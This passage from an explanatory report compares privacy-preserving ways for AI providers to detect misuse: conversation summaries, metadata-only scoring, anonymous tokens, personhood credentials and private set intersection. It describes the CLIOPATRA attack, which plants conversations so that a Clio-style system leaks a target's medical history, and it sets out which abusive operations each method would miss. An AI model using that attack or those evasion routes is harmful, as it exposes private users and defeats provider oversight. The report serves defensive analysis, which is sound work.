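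The guarantee that no single conversation can noticeably change the output also protects abusers, such as a scammer who makes only one incriminating request. A large operation is easier to detect because the guarantee weakens as the number of its conversations grows.

Anthropic has since renamed its system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing them. When the results revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the summaries to its safety team. It acknowledged that errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

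Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the summaries tend to exaggerate harm. For example, a summary may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A reviewer who relied on the summary alone could punish someone for a harmless conversation, so staff still need to read some conversations before closing accounts.

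Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group in future studies, which will make the research version even less likely to reveal a small operation.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a more worrying result from an attack on a local copy of Clio. The simulated attacker already knew a few facts about a target and planted conversations designed to make the system reveal the target's illness. In tests with artificial medical chats, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer.

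Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data, and most planted conversations would not be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance. An operator with thousands of accounts could also plant many conversations, though few operators would have a reason to use them to uncover a stranger's medical history. The attacker must also see the summaries, so the danger is greater for published research than for internal safety work.

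### Keeping measurements and deleting the text

A provider could calculate what it needs when each exchange ends, then immediately delete the text. It might keep the time, the length, a classifier's score, the MinHash numbers for the prompt, and a coded version of the customer's payment card. Such records can support good detection. Facebook's SynchroTrap, for example, worked without analysing what anyone had written.

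A provider that deletes conversations after a classifier scores them can't review the text when someone disputes a score. Suppose an account gets a high fraud score and its owner says she is a novelist writing about a romance scam. The provider's staff can't check her explanation, and she can prove it only if she kept a copy. The provider also can't run a better classifier on old conversations, so an operation that the first version missed stays undetected until it sends new requests.

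This method would probably miss GTG-30006, the Iranian hacker who split surveillance tools into ordinary-looking tasks, because each task would score low and the scores would not show that the tasks were related. MinHash numbers would not help much, because they show whether prompts share wording but not their content.

The coded payment card would normally be a hash, the same kind of random-looking but repeatable number that MinHash uses for shingles. Two accounts with the same card produce the same hash, so the provider can link them without storing the card number.

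In 2024, staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous. An attacker can hash every possible phone number or social security number and look for a match. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion per second needs at most ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but the provider has the key and could still reverse the hashes.

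Hashed data can be used to harm someone even if nobody reverses the hash. The FTC accused the company Nomi of tracking people inside shops through hashed identifiers from their phones. It also accused the counselling service BetterHelp of sending hashed email addresses to Facebook, which allegedly matched them to users and learned who was seeking mental health help.

European regulators take a similar view. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of EU data protection authorities, describes an advertising company that receives only pseudonyms derived from people's devices. The pseudonyms are personal data because the company uses them to tell people apart and treat them differently. A provider does the same when it uses a hashed card number to find a banned customer's new account. Deleting the original number makes a leak less harmful, but data protection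 law still applies.

### Proving something without saying who you are

Anonymous credentials let a user prove a fact, such as having a valid subscription, without identifying themselves. Many rely on a blind signature, which lets the signer sign a document without seeing it, much like signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

In a toy version, the provider signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again, which gives back the original number.

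1. The user picks the token 4 and a random disguise, 5. They multiply 4 by 5³, which leaves a remainder of 5, and send that to the provider.
2. The provider checks that the user has a subscription and signs the 5. The result is 14.
3. The user removes the disguise by dividing by 5 in remainder arithmetic. This leaves 16, because 16 × 5 = 80 has the same remainder as 14.
4. Later, the user presents the token 4 with the signature 16. The provider cubes 16, gets a remainder of 4, and accepts it.

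The provider saw only 5 and 14 when it signed, so it cannot connect the token to the person who requested it. It keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret exponent from numbers this small.

Privacy Pass, an internet standard for such tokens, can use these signatures, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Apple's Private Access Tokens are built on Privacy Pass. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains that each user gets a limited batch of one-time tokens and can show them to websites without letting the sites link the visits (Mozilla, 2026). Mozilla considers this evidence that rate limits work, but objects that Apple's system depends on checking the user's device. Someone whose device doesn't qualify would need another way to get access.

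A model provider could give each subscriber 100 tokens a day and require one per request. To match Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an operator would need about 30,000 subscriptions instead of the 3,500 accounts Alibaba used. Moonshot sent about 30,000 requests a day, so it would have needed only about 300 subscriptions, far fewer than the 5,380 accounts it had. The same limit would frustrate an honest programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

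Full anonymity also deprives the provider of the history it uses to investigate an account. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft proposal for software that visits websites, allows limits on each agent but not blocklists or audits of agents' behaviour. Other designs keep more control. Cloudflare says anonymous credentials can let a site block a specific malicious user without identifying them. This would be especially useful with AI agents, because blocking a whole agent platform can shut out honest users too.

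### What a personhood credential can prove

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a real person. A government or another trusted organisation would issue at most one per person, for instance to everyone with a tax number. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link these pseudonyms, even if they worked together.

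Unlike one-time tokens, a pseudonym lets a provider follow one account over time and recognise a banned user who tries to return, without having the person's name or face. It also makes it harder for providers to work together, because a pseudonym banned by OpenAI would match nothing in Anthropic's records.

Adler and colleagues argue for the general idea without favouring a particular design, so they give no recall or false positive rate. The benefit is fairly clear against some operations. The person behind GTG-54006 would have one account instead of 29, and someone who wanted 5,000 accounts would have to find 5,000 people. But if several organisations issued credentials, one person might collect several. Business API accounts would also need a different check because they belong to companies rather than individuals.

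Operations that already employ people would have much less trouble. The Chinese "cyber special operations" had 300 operators in a single province, and each could prove that they were a person. The gig workers GTG-15001 hired for its dating apps could also have opened accounts for it. A scam compound could order its captives to use their credentials. Other people would probably sell or lend their credentials, as more than a million Facebook users did with their accounts in return for likes.

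The credential shows that a person exists, but not who is giving the orders or whether the person agreed. A ban could also do more lasting damage than it does today. If a compound forced a trafficked worker to use their credential and the provider banned it permanently, the worker might be unable to open an account after escaping. A fair system would need a way to restore victims' access, and operators would then try to pose as victims.

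### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two providers may want to know whether they have banned the same customers but have no right to see each other's lists. Private set intersection lets them find the overlap. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) explains that participants learn only about records that match.

Suppose provider A has banned Ana, Bo and Cy, and provider B has banned Bo and Di. A public rule turns each person's email address into a number. Each provider then chooses a secret exponent, 3 for A and 5 for B, raises the numbers to that power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

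| Person | Banned by | Public number | With A's exponent | With B's exponent | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 2 | 8 | Not calculated | 16 |
| Bo | A and B | 3 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Cy | A | 5 | 10 | Not calculated | 19 |
| Di | B | 7 | Not calculated | 17 | 14 |

A sends 8, 4 and 10 to B, which applies its own exponent and returns 16, 12 and 19 in the same order. B sends 13 and 17 to A, which turns them into 12 and 14. Bo's address becomes 12 whichever exponent is applied first. A learns that B has banned Bo too, along with one other person, but not that the other person is Di. As with blind signatures, a real system would need far larger numbers.

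The method finds only exact matches, so an operator who uses a new email address and card at each provider would escape it. It also can't match a way of working, such as asking for exactly 50 tweets at a time. A match on a popular VPN address would be weak evidence. A dishonest participant could add someone's address out of curiosity and learn whether the other company had banned them.

Requiring a match to appear on more participants' lists can reduce chance matches. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes a method that reveals only the network addresses that appear on at least a chosen number of lists. As with Clio's minimum group size, operations that fall below the threshold stay hidden. If five providers set the threshold at three, for example, the method would miss an operation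 that used only two of them.

Security teams have moved towards this kind of sharing. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, published a format for sharing sensitive indicators such as financial details and planned to add private set intersection. *Anonymous CTI Sharing* proposes adding private set intersection to OpenCTI, a popular open-source platform for information about attackers. No AI provider appears to have announced that it uses this method to compare banned accounts, and published descriptions of tips between OpenAI, Anthropic and WhatsApp do not mention it.

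### Opening conversations last

The table compares the methods by what they protect and what they make harder to detect.

| Method | Privacy gained | Detection lost | Operation it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that hide small groups | Staff do not read individual conversations | Small groups, names and other details | GTG-54006, with 29 accounts |
| Measurements without text | A leak or court order exposes no conversations | Checking old decisions and connecting separate tasks | GTG-30006, with its divided work |
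| One-time anonymous tokens | The provider cannot link requests to a customer | The history of each account | Moonshot's pool, with few requests per account |
| Personhood credentials | The provider does not need a name or face | Links between accounts at different companies | A scam centre with real staff |
| Private set intersection | Companies do not see each other's full lists | Anything without an exact match | An operator with new details at each provider |

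A provider can combine several of these methods by examining the least revealing records first. It would use metadata, such as payment details and request times, to select accounts whose conversations a machine would summarize. Staff would open the conversations only if the summary also looked suspicious.

Suppose the first test in the earlier example of a million accounts uses only metadata and flags 10,890 of them. A model summarises those accounts, and the second test leaves about 920 for staff to open. If the two tests' errors are independent, about 200 of those would belong to innocent customers, so staff would read the conversations of about one innocent customer in 5,000.

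However, this approach misses 280 of the 1,000 abusive accounts, including 100 whose content nobody summarises. It might miss LKM Company, because a real advertising agency with one account and a regular workload has unremarkable metadata, and the company's invented journalists appeared only in the text. A provider would still need other reasons to inspect an account's content, such as a tip or an alert from a filter that checks requests as they arrive. Those filters have to process content from the start to block a dangerous reply.

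Metadata can reveal people's sleep and relationships, which is a serious objection to treating it as the harmless first stage. The EDPB draft sets three tests for anonymous data: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other records, or infer something about the person from it. To find an operation, a provider must isolate accounts, link them and infer who controls them, so metadata that passed all three tests would be nearly useless for detection.

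Staff would also open more conversations from night workers, frequent travellers and people who use VPNs for safety, because these users would trigger the first test more often than office workers. A provider could reduce this by keeping hourly counts instead of exact times, deleting them after a few weeks, and measuring how often each kind of signal leads staff to an innocent person. If the overnight activity signal mostly selected nurses, the provider could stop using it to choose which accounts staff open.
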